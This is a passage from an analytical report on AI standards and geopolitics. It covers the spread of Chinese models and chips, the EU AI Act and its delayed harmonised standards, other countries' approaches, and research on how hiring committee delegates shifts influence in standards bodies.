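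China's chip makers have not agreed on common interfaces even at home. On 14 April 2026, more than 80 experts from 50 organisations met in Beijing to review ten draft standards for AI chips and computing. One draft, which would let programmers write software once and run it on different makers' chips, received overwhelmingly negative comments because many major chip producers couldn't meet its requirements. Until Chinese companies agree on such a standard, a foreign customer that buys Huawei's chips will learn Huawei's programming tools rather than a Chinese national standard.

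### Who uses Chinese models and chips

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly. In November 2025 researchers from MIT, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and other institutions estimated that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of open models over the previous year, slightly more than American developers. OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models, reported that Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1% of its traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

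Wong and Fedasiuk argue that the spread of cheap Chinese models risks entrenching Chinese standards. OpenRouter's figures are better evidence that customers can switch than that standards are becoming entrenched. A model family that gains so much traffic in a year can lose it just as quickly, because a programmer may only have to change the model's name in a request and retest the application. OpenRouter's customers are probably quicker to switch than a bank or ministry, though, since they chose a service that makes switching easy.

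The figures for individual countries are also hard to interpret. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. All three countries later signed the WAICO treaty. But many American AI services are unavailable there, and all three governments were already on good terms with China. Poor relations with the United States could therefore explain both their use of DeepSeek and their support for a Chinese organisation.

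Huawei's AI chips had a much smaller presence abroad, at least in 2025. That June, an American export official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025 and would deliver most or all of them to customers in China. In May, a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a project using 3,000 of Huawei's chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Huawei has since released newer chips, so these numbers may understate its current exports.

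Many customers use models from both countries. Rhodium Group finds that companies increasingly reserve expensive frontier models for difficult work and give routine tasks to cheap open-weight ones. They can also run the open-weight models on their own computers, so the developer can't cut off access. When a country's companies buy from both, their purchases don't indicate whose proposals its national standards body would support at ISO.

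A model can also spread without the rules that governed its development. Wong and Fedasiuk describe Chinese requirements on the data developers may use, the content their models may generate, and the registration and review they must complete before offering a service. A company in Brazil that downloads a Chinese model doesn't have to register it with the Chinese authorities. But the model keeps whatever behaviour the developer trained into it, including any reluctance to discuss subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

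Users can also change how a Chinese model answers political questions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Most users won't retrain a model, so Chinese models may still affect what people read about China. That would be a serious political effect, but it is different from a government or committee adopting a Chinese standard.

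China has a better chance of spreading standards through connected devices. Rhodium Group expects China to be strong in "physical AI", meaning AI in robots, vehicles and factory equipment, because it makes many of the devices and the wireless networks that link them. A factory's robots, sensors and network equipment need to work together, so the first supplier's interfaces can limit which products the factory can buy later. Rhodium Group notes that this advantage depends on access to foreign markets, which the United States and its partners could restrict through security requirements for networks.

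### Evidence from mobile networks and railways

Replacing installed equipment can be expensive, as it has been in mobile networks. The US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small carriers remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, but the estimated cost later rose to almost $5 billion. In 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, accepting costs of up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years to the 5G rollout. GPPi describes the results of the wider American campaign against Chinese 5G equipment as mixed.

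Ericsson and Nokia build 5G equipment to the same 3GPP specifications as Huawei, so an operator could replace Huawei without changing standards, and its customers' phones would still work. 3GPP completed its first full set of 5G specifications in 2018, before the first large commercial networks opened in 2019. Sales of 5G equipment therefore can't explain what those specifications contain, although earlier sales probably helped pay for the engineers and research that Huawei brought to 3GPP.

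A standard can succeed in a large home market without spreading abroad. China's own third-generation mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, went into commercial use in 2009 and gained more than 200 million users in China, but hardly any foreign operator adopted it. Operators elsewhere had already invested in other standards. The European standard GSM better supports the view that exports spread standards, since it became the most widely used mobile standard in the world. But several manufacturers could supply it, so a country that adopted GSM didn't have to depend on one company.

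Railway exports come closer to what both governments hope for. Chinese companies built Kenya's Mombasa–Nairobi railway, which opened in 2017, to Chinese standards, so the operator now needs parts, maintenance and trained staff that suit those standards. In Hungary, Chinese companies working on the Budapest–Belgrade line had to meet the EU's technical rules instead. Chinese standards applied in Kenya because the buyer accepted them in the contract. An AI export contract could likewise require a particular security standard or testing method.

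None of these cases shows that buyers later vote with the seller. Clingendael argues, however, that countries that adopt Chinese standards under bilateral agreements, especially those that can't develop their own, come to depend on them and are then more likely to propose or accept them in international bodies. It also reports that practitioners have seen China persuade other countries to vote with it, even though the rules don't officially allow countries to align their votes.

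Those reports concern standards in general, and China might have won the votes through diplomacy, aid or the quality of its proposals. To isolate the effect of exports, a researcher would need to compare how countries voted before and after they bought Chinese equipment, and how similar countries that bought from other suppliers voted. The public record isn't detailed enough for this. ITU did not adopt Huawei's New IP proposal, even though Huawei was the world's largest seller of telecommunications equipment when it made the proposal, which gives some reason to doubt that exports win votes.

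### The European buyer's view

Lock-in gives European governments a reason to hesitate before buying. GPPi warns that the United States could make access to its best chips or models conditional on buying other American products, or use that access as leverage in unrelated trade negotiations. A good American package with cheap financing might also tie Europe's own AI companies more closely to American suppliers.

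GPPi doesn't assume that the American government has a plan to do this. It also considers a less alarming explanation, that officials disagree about the programme's purpose and are looking to industry for direction, and thinks the truth is between the two. It expects much of the effort to go to contested markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. Even so, the risk to Europe doesn't depend entirely on the programme's original purpose, because a later administration could use the dependence that sales had created.

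The programme also has advantages for Europe. American systems are often better than the alternatives, and a country that waits for a European equivalent may have to use weaker ones for years. Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens have shown interest in the programme, which could help them sell abroad as members of American-led consortia. The French developer Mistral could supply the main model in a package, but only for France, because the rules allow a foreign company to do this only in its home country.

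IFP recognises that many governments want American technology without depending on it. It suggests placing data centres in the buyer's country and using "confidential computing", in which the hardware protects data even while a program is processing it. These measures could address a European ministry's concerns about privacy and which country's courts have jurisdiction over its data.

Buying American AI through the cloud doesn't guarantee continued access. IFP counts the American provider's ability to withdraw access as a security advantage of cloud exports, and Rhodium Group describes how an American export control abruptly cut off every user of Anthropic's Fable 5 model soon after its launch in 2026. To protect itself, a European buyer needs to be able to move its data and applications to another supplier, so it has a reason to support interfaces that several companies can implement, even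 while it buys American products.

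## Can a large importing market set the rules instead?

A company selling in a large market has to meet that market's legal requirements, so an importing government can set terms for AI products even if the leading developers are all abroad. The European Union is the main example. Its AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU and relies on European standards for much of the technical detail. By early December 2026, however, only one of those standards had legal effect, and the EU had postponed the rules that depend on the others.

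### From the AI Act to a European standard

The Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that performs a safety function in a lift. The "provider", meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. It also needs a quality management system. The Act states these requirements in general terms and doesn't explain, for example, how to measure the accuracy of a hiring tool.

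Since 1985, EU legislators have set essential requirements and left standards bodies to write the detail. The European Commission starts the process by requesting standards. Its current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and methods for checking compliance. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. As at ISO, national standards bodies appoint the experts and vote on the texts. Commission officials attend meetings and comment on drafts but don't write them.

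Once a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and the request. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements listed in an annex to the standard. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to show by other means that its system complies.

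A committee therefore decides much of what companies do to meet the requirements the EU sets in law. Foreign companies can influence that committee through employees whom a national standards body appoints. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The European Commission replied that it held no official statistics on the experts' employers, but cited a JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This doesn't settle the complaint, because "independents" could include consultants working for technology companies. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

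### One standard and two new deadlines

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only standard with legal effect. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which sets out what a provider's quality management system must contain. A company that follows EN 18286 still has no cited standard for showing that its product is accurate or secure. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) calls the standard one of the first building blocks of a larger set.

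| | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the high-risk standards | April 2025 | Late 2026 (target) |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, moved the two legal deadlines. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. In the preamble, the European Union blamed the change on late standards and on member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment systems that the Act requires.

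The standards were late partly because the Commission first requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so JTC 21 began work on requirements that could still change. By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. It revised its request that June and gave JTC 21 only ten more weeks, until 31 August, but the committee missed that deadline as well.

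JTC 21 has since tried to work faster. At a meeting in Copenhagen, it adopted strict time limits for dealing with comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's newsletter (ETUC, 2025). Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that CEN and CENELEC will also publish six of the most delayed drafts directly if they pass the enquiry vote. Skipping the separate final vote saves time, but it removes a chance for national bodies to reject a text after the committee has revised it.

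The risk management standard will probably miss its target of late 2026. DIN, the German standards body, was taking public comments on the draft until 11 November (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). EN 18286 took about nine months from the end of its enquiry to its citation. If the risk standard takes as long after the German consultation, the Commission will cite it in August 2027, less than four months before the first high-risk rules apply. Large companies can prepare from the draft, but a small foreign supplier may not want to pay for changes that the final text could make unnecessary.

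The EU also lacks standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, says the Commission has not yet requested any. Developers can instead sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, but this doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

### Why Europe didn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

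ISO/IEC 42001 was already available in December 2023, and using it would have saved JTC 21 a lot of drafting. The request allows European standards to draw on ISO and IEC texts, but only if they are compatible with the AI Act's purpose, definitions and obligations. The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17, found fundamental differences in the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system, and ruled the standard unsuitable. In September 2024, ETUC (2024) reported that JTC 21 had also cited the European context in declining to develop two other important standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC.

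An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how an organisation manages AI, whereas the Act is a product law concerned with whether a particular system could harm people. The draft European risk standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), makes the same distinction in its scope, which describes the document as "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

| | ISO and IEC's general approach | Draft European standard |
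|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | The effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whether good or bad | The probability and severity of harm |
| Main concern | The organisation and its aims | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| What the company assesses | Its work with AI as a whole | Each AI system, including foreseeable misuse |

Suppose a Canadian company sells software that ranks job applicants. The software wrongly gives low scores to people with employment gaps caused by illness, so 100 suitable applicants a year miss out on an interview. The company expects one lawsuit every five years, costing €200,000, or an average of €40,000 a year. It could reasonably buy insurance and leave the software unchanged.

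Insurance does not help the rejected applicants. Under the Act, the company has to estimate how likely and how serious the harm to them is, and try to remove the cause through better design. If some risk remains, the company must add safeguards and tell employers how to use the software properly. It then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society. A careful company with a certificate might have found and fixed the problem. The European draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't fix the level, so two companies could follow it and tolerate different error rates.

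To sell in Europe, the Canadian company could reuse its staff training, data records and procedures for handling incidents. It would still need a separate risk file for the hiring software, with criteria based on harm to applicants, tests for the intended use, and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. It would also have to check its management system against EN 18286. If a bank elsewhere required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the company would need a second audit to get one.

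The European draft still borrows heavily from international standards, mostly from outside SC 42. It takes its definition of risk management from an ISO and IEC guide on medical devices, and its "risk management file" from ISO 14971, the standard on medical-device risk. A manufacturer of AI-based scanners may therefore find the European text more familiar than a software company would.

The EU also has to justify departing from international standards where the WTO's TBT Agreement applies. It can argue that ISO/IEC 42001 serves a different purpose, as the Commission has found, but WTO judges have not ruled on that argument.

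### China's voluntary standard

In China, a standard can become a condition of sale without a legal presumption like the EU's. The voluntary October 2025 standard GB/T 46347-2025 grades organisations on how they plan for, communicate, assess, treat, monitor and review AI risk. The China Electronics Standardization Institute has announced pilot assessments in software, internet services, finance and defence.

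SESEC expects large or state-affiliated Chinese companies to start asking European suppliers for such assessments, and warns that compliance may soon become a practical requirement for market access. It says other voluntary Chinese standards have developed this way. If a state-owned bank accepted bids only from suppliers with a certain grade, a foreign company would need that grade to bid, even though no law required it. SESEC's warning is still a forecast, and SESEC gives no example of a supplier losing a contract for lacking a grade under this standard.

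The Chinese standard is closer to the international approach than the European draft is. It draws on ISO/IEC 23894 and on a national standard identical to ISO 31000, and like both, it covers how an organisation manages risk. A good grade under the Chinese standard therefore wouldn't show that a particular product met the AI Act's requirements, even though some of the preparation overlaps.

China also drew on a safety framework from its own cybersecurity standards committee, so SC 42 doesn't control what Chinese assessors look for. A foreign company that already follows ISO/IEC 23894 would still have to learn the Chinese scoring system and cover the risks China has added.

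### Do foreign companies take EU rules home?

Bradford's theory predicts that companies will follow a large market's strict rules everywhere if making separate versions would cost more. It is too early to observe this for high-risk AI, because the rules don't apply until December 2027. The evidence so far comes mainly from privacy law, general-purpose models and other countries' legislation.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the usual precedent for a large market setting rules that companies follow elsewhere. Companies rebuilt the systems they used to store data and obtain consent, and many then had no reason to maintain a weaker system outside the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Christoph, who doubts that AI will follow this pattern. A developer can sell the same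 model everywhere but supply the full risk assessment and documentation only to European customers. Building the model is the expensive part, so a second set of documents adds little to the cost.

Changes to the model itself are harder to confine to Europe. Schwab and colleagues also cite Iradukunda, who argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model rather than to individual products. Since customising a model for each market would be expensive, companies that signed the code should apply those measures worldwide. Similarly, if the Canadian hiring company corrected the treatment of employment gaps for European customers, it would probably use the corrected version in Canada too, but it might not give Canadian employers the European risk file.

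OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign. The signatures are weaker evidence of European influence than they seem, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published their own policies on dangerous capabilities before the code existed. To show that the code changed these three companies' behaviour, a researcher would have to find a test or safeguard that they introduced because of it and also used outside Europe.

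A company can also withhold a product from Europe. Meta's 2024 licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images gave no rights to companies based in the EU, although European consumers could still use products built with them. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, mainly the privacy rules on training data. Bradford's theory assumes that companies can't afford to leave the market, but Meta withheld only one product and stayed in the market.

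Few other governments have copied the EU's binding rules on general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU itself. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these four areas, which were assessing serious risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses, and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were binding, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The EU may not be the reason these governments address similar subjects, since the G7's work on AI covers many of them.

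The study doesn't cover laws on particular high-risk uses, where there are closer parallels with the EU. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring. This resembles the EU's approach, but that alone doesn't prove that the Korean legislature acted because of the EU or that Korean companies asked for matching rules.

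### American pressure

The United States has opposed some of the EU's AI rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU objected in writing to the draft code of practice. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American companies. Because Europe depends on imported chips, the threat to restrict them gives the United States a way to counter Europe's power as a market.

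There is no clear evidence that American pressure caused the EU to postpone the high-risk rules, though it may have made the decision easier. The official reasons were real problems. National authorities were unprepared, and the standards for meeting the rules were unfinished, which would have been a good reason to postpone even without that pressure. European companies also wanted a delay. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

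The EU also kept most of the requirements. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU only gained more time. If that is right, foreign companies will still face the main high-risk rules in 2027 and 2028. But the delay has already weakened the rules' influence abroad, because companies have had less reason to redesign their products and other governments can't yet see how well the rules work.

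Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, expects continuing trouble. Leicht thinks earlier European technology rules spread while they attracted little political attention, which is no longer the case. AI is now so important to the American government that enforcing the rules against a leading developer could become a diplomatic dispute. The first large fine on an American AI company would test this view better than the postponement does.

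### What smaller importers can do

A small country can adopt another market's rules, most easily if it is already inside the European standards system. Besides Serbia, CEN and CENELEC have members in six countries outside the EU, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, and these members have the same duty to adopt European standards. BSI, the British standards body, issued EN 18286 as a British standard in July 2026, according to its announcement, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). British companies can use the standard to sell in the EU, but its publication didn't bring the AI Act into British law.

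Britain also has a vote on the text, but a country outside CEN and CENELEC wouldn't get one by copying it. Such a country would save drafting costs, and companies exporting to it could reuse their European paperwork. However, it would depend on a committee that has no duty to consider its languages, employers or courts. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports criticism that European rules may not suit developing countries' economies, social norms or enforcement capacity. For example, a regulator with five staff might be unable to check a long risk file.

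Writing separate rules is difficult too. Okolo and Raji find that one of the Nigerian bills they examined requires risk assessments but doesn't sort AI systems by level of risk or include technical specifications. Critics of a Kenyan bill that would license AI work say it has weak enforcement and could hold back innovation. Both countries could use international standards for definitions and procedures while deciding for themselves which uses to restrict.

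Neighbouring countries can also combine their markets by adopting a shared requirement, which can attract suppliers that separate national requirements would drive away. Suppose a developer expects to earn $200,000 from a product in each of ten countries, and each test for local languages and laws costs $300,000. If every country demands its own test, the developer will leave all ten. If they all accept one common test, the developer can spend $300,000 on testing and earn $2 million.

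The African Union, which has 55 members, endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. It covers risks that the EU's classification doesn't emphasise, such as electronic waste, data centres' water use, and the loss of indigenous knowledge. But the strategy is not binding, and the member states haven't agreed on a common test or a body to enforce one. Until they do, a foreign developer has to deal with each government separately.

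Waiting takes the least effort at first. A country that copied the EU's timetable in 2024 would have had to revise it in 2026, while one that waited can learn from the EU's experience. The country that waits can also use the powers it already has. Schwab and colleagues found that, in their sample, four in five bodies overseeing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. A banking regulator, for example, can require a bank to test an AI system before using it to approve loans, whoever developed the model.

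A government that waits to set conditions risks lock-in, because a supplier has less reason to accept them once hospitals and ministries depend on its system. A government that isn't ready to legislate can reduce this risk in its next contract by requiring access for testing and a way to move its data elsewhere.

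## Does influence over standards move with researchers and engineers?

Committees write most of the detail in European and international AI standards. The engineers who sit on them sometimes change employers or countries, as do the researchers who build the most capable AI models. The two groups' moves affect standards differently, though politicians often call both groups "AI talent". A company that hires a well-connected committee engineer probably gains some influence over what the committee writes. The main studies of where leading AI researchers live and work don't cover standards, so any effect of researchers' migration on standards has to be inferred.

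### Two kinds of expert

Suppose an engineer in Stockholm who has spent ten years on standards committees leaves Ericsson for Huawei's local office. Sweden's standards body can keep appointing her as an expert at ISO, so a count of experts by country would not change. But Huawei now employs someone who knows which delegates will object to a draft and why. If a Chinese-born researcher moves from a laboratory in California to one in Beijing, China becomes better able to build AI models, but SC 42's membership and votes do not change.

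The effect of hiring a delegate also depends on who holds the vote. A new employee brings a vote only in bodies where each expert has one, as in many IEEE projects. The US-China Business Council's *China in International Standards Setting* (2020) calls this a "one-expert-one-vote" basis. In other bodies, the employer gains the person's knowledge and contacts.

### What a company gains by hiring a delegate

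Dokko and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Social Capital for Hire?*, tested whether those contacts help the new employer. They studied two committees of the Telecommunications Industry Association, an American trade body that wrote standards for mobile phones. Each member company had one vote, however many people it sent. Attendance lists from 1991 to 2000 covered 936 meetings and 2,187 people. The final analysis included 186 companies and 301 moves between them. Dokko and Rosenkopf identified half of the moves from changes of employer in the attendance lists and the other half from patent records.

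They measured a person's connections by how often that person had attended meetings with other delegates in the two years before the move, and a company's connections in a similar way. In 1996, for example, Alltel sent one person to each of three meetings where Bellcore had four, which gave the pair a score of three. The best-connected company each year scored 100 overall.

Dokko and Rosenkopf measured a company's influence in two ways. They counted the formal projects from 1996 to 2000 that contained its patented technology, and the new projects from 1998 to 2000 whose document editor worked for the company. The editor is usually also the main author. The two counts were only weakly correlated (0.16), so they probably measure different kinds of influence.

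Dokko and Rosenkopf first tested whether hiring well-connected people increased a company's own connections, and then whether it increased the company's influence. Finally, they tested whether the effect on influence shrank once they took the company's own connections into account. If it shrank, this would suggest that the new employee helps by connecting the company to others. They also controlled for the company's size, patents and committee posts, and for the new employees' own patents, to separate contacts from technical skill.

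| | Company's own connections | Projects with its patents | Projects it edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections of new employees | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Change in that effect as the company sends more delegates per meeting | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Connections of new employees, after allowing for the company's own | – | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Company's own connections | – | 0.03 | 0.06 |

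The first column is in points on the connection scale. In the other two, a coefficient of 0.02 means that one extra point is associated with about 2% more projects. A new employee with 20 points would have been a fairly regular participant, since AT&T's delegates in 1995 ranged from about 4 to 45. Hiring such a person is associated with a rise of 1.2 points in the company's own connections and about 50% more projects containing its patents. The average company had only 0.16 such projects a year, so a 50% increase would bring it to 0.24.

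Companies that already sent several people to the same meetings gained less from a hire, because the new employee's contacts overlapped with those of colleagues. By a rough calculation from the coefficients, a company that sends two delegates to each meeting gains a little over half as many connections from the same hire as a company that sends one.

Dokko and Rosenkopf conclude that hiring raises a company's influence largely by increasing the company's own connections. The coefficients support this less strongly than the significance tests do. Multiplying the effect of hiring on connections (0.06) by the effect of connections on patented projects (0.03) gives about 0.002, roughly a tenth of the overall effect of hiring (0.02). For editing, the same calculation gives about a fifth. The comparison is inexact because the models differ. The model of connections compared each company with itself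 over time, but the influence models didn't fully remove lasting differences between companies. A plausible explanation for the gap is that part of the overall effect may arise because influential companies attract well-connected engineers.

Losing people had no consistent direct effect on a company's influence. Former colleagues can often take over a relationship, and an engineer who leaves may remain a friendly contact at another company. When a company was withdrawing from some subcommittees, departures were associated with fewer patented projects but more edited ones than departures at other times. Dokko and Rosenkopf suggest that this is because patents stay with the company, while an editor who changes jobs keeps the post. About 6.3% of the people who moved were editors, compared with 2.7% of those who didn't.

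Dokko and Rosenkopf checked whether companies gain support in committees because they are important customers, whoever represents them. They separated out the phone operators, which buy equipment from many of the other members, and the results didn't change. One engineer told them that coalitions often follow trading relationships but that trust makes agreement easier.

The data come from one American body in the 1990s and compare companies, not countries. The finding should apply best to AI committees where the same people meet often and negotiate over details. It may apply less to large online meetings where most experts say nothing.

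### Who employs the delegates

The chair of a standards group decides when the group has reached agreement, so companies have good reason to want their own employees as chairs. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, asked whether people become chairs because of their personal attributes or their employer. They collected 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF, and followed 5,250 changes of employer to see whether the same person had a better chance of becoming a chair at one company than at another.

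Personal experience mattered most in determining who chaired 3GPP meetings. Between 2014 and 2017, the average chair had been to 113 earlier meetings, twice as many as the average participant, and had first attended more than twelve years before. Employees of the 20 most active companies held 82% of the chairs, largely because those companies employed more experienced people and participated more in standards work generally.

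Moving to one of the five most active companies (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm) significantly improved a person's chances at the IETF, where people officially take part as individuals, but not at 3GPP. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP's rules on balance between companies and regions may explain the difference. Qualcomm and Intel, which both take part in these bodies, have helped fund the research centre where Baron worked.

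A company can therefore gain a chair position by hiring an experienced person who later becomes chair, or occasionally by hiring a sitting chair. A 3GPP chair who moves to another company needs a letter of support from the new employer, and the working group must agree by consensus to let the chair stay in the post.

In their later study, Baron and Kanevskaia found that Huawei had recruited far more people with experience of standards bodies than any other company, and they expected this to bring it more leadership posts. They don't say how many of the recruits came from Western companies, but people living in Europe held 59% of 3GPP chairs in 2014–2017, so a company seeking experienced leaders would naturally look there.

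In *3GPP Delegate*, an undated advertisement for a job at its research centre in Cambridge, England, Huawei asks for at least five years' experience in working groups and a record of getting proposals through. The duties include securing "leadership and rapporteur roles". Advertisements like this are evidence of intent, and many of Huawei's competitors presumably want the same skills.

A company can also send more people, but Dokko and Rosenkopf's results suggest that each additional delegate at the same meeting brings fewer new contacts. At a round of 3GPP meetings in Chennai, Samsung sent 41 people, Huawei 40, Qualcomm 30, Ericsson 25 and Nokia 18, according to Electronic Design's *China's Huawei seeks to dominate 5G standards development*. Ericsson's head of standardisation, Jan Färjh, said his company didn't intend to "flood the process" and preferred to compete on competence. A large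 delegation can still follow more subjects at once, which matters when dozens of groups meet in the same week.

Delegates may also come under pressure from outside the committee. A speaker at a Defense One (2021) event said that a representative of Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, voted for a Qualcomm proposal, faced a furious reaction in China and later switched to Huawei's. The order of events was probably different, because the 3GPP votes took place in 2016, while the public anger and the reply from Lenovo's co-founder, Liu Chuanzhi, came in 2018. The anger can't explain the 2016 votes, but Liu's promise that Chinese companies would stand together could well affect later ones, and an engineer's contacts are of limited use to a company that has to vote with its national champion.

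The United States Studies Centre noted that a multinational company can have experts in several national delegations. Suppose an American company has staff on the committees that prepare the American, British, Irish and Canadian positions on a draft. It has no vote of its own at ISO, but it can make the same argument in all four committees before the national bodies vote. If it transfers an engineer from Seattle to Dublin, the United States loses an expert and Ireland gains one, while the company's total stays the same. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens in SC 42.

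### When American companies stayed away

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List. Companies need a licence to supply foreign organisations on the list with certain American goods, software or technology. "Technology" includes technical information, so an engineer could break the rules by explaining a design at a meeting. American companies had to decide whether discussing a draft standard with Huawei's delegates counted as an export.

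The standards bodies were also unsure how to deal with listed companies. The IEEE issued a statement on the subject on 29 May, and 3GPP issued one on 3 June. Both later withdrew or reversed their statements after members objected, according to Baron and Kanevskaia. The IEEE had at first stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, but it lifted that restriction within a week.

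Some American companies told their engineers to say less in standards meetings or to stay away. In 2020, TechCentral reported critics' complaints that unclear policies had caused many companies to "lose their seat at the table to competitors". Most of the public evidence is complaints like this one, from people who wanted the rules changed. There is no reliable count of the meetings companies missed or the proposals they lost.

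The complaint is plausible, though, and it doesn't contradict Dokko and Rosenkopf's finding that losing staff did little harm. Colleagues can keep up the company's contacts when one delegate leaves, but not when the whole company stops attending. If a company's score fell from 40 to 20 because it missed half its meetings, the coefficient of 0.03 would imply about 45% fewer projects containing its patents. This assumes that the connections themselves produce the influence, which the study couldn't prove, and that American committees in the 1990s are a fair guide to international ones in 2019.

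Companies that stay away from standards committees also lose information. In *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, Bar and Leiponen (2014) found that companies in a wireless standards body were more likely to support a committee if its founder worked on technology unlike their own. Bar and Leiponen see committees partly as places where companies learn from one another and find research partners. An American company that stayed away from Huawei's committees because of the listing would have learned less about Huawei's technology.

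In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share less sensitive technology with Huawei and its affiliates without a licence, provided that they did so to develop a standard. The exemption did not cover other companies on the department's Entity List, which since October 2019 had included several Chinese AI companies, such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. American engineers who met staff from those companies in a committee still had to work out what they could say. The department extended the exemption to other companies on the list in September 2022 and revised its definition of standards work again in July 2024.

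SC 42 approved the project for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, in October 2020, so almost two of the three years of drafting passed before the exemption covered companies like SenseTime. There is no public evidence that the delay changed the text, and engineers have to reveal much less about their products to draft a management standard than a 5G specification. The risk would be greater for standards on testing advanced models or securing AI chips, where a useful comment may contain sensitive technical details. In 2024 the United States Studies Centre was still asking governments to give experts clearer instructions on what they could discuss.

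### Where leading AI researchers train and work

Most counts of leading AI researchers use people who published papers at NeurIPS, a large annual research conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, counted samples of authors from 2019 and 2022. The Economist repeated the method with almost 4,000 researchers who wrote 600 papers from December 2025. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the main results for the two earlier years. All three counts use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to where they come from.

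| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Working at an American institution | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Those with a Chinese first degree who stayed in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

The share of authors with a first degree from China grew mainly between 2019 and 2022. It has hardly changed since then, but more of these authors have stayed in China. Among Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 12% had returned to China by 2019 and 28% by 2025.

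Researchers who were already established in the United States have mostly remained. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 authors from the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and worked or studied at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The Economist's figure of 28% is compatible with this because it covers a different group, which is everyone who presented in 2025 after studying abroad, including people who went home straight after graduating.

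NeurIPS papers are also an imperfect measure of who the best researchers are. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need conference papers for promotion, whereas many of the strongest American researchers work in laboratories that publish little. A researcher who leaves an American university for an American company that publishes little may disappear from the sample, while one who moves to a Chinese university stays in it. The counts may therefore exaggerate China's gain.

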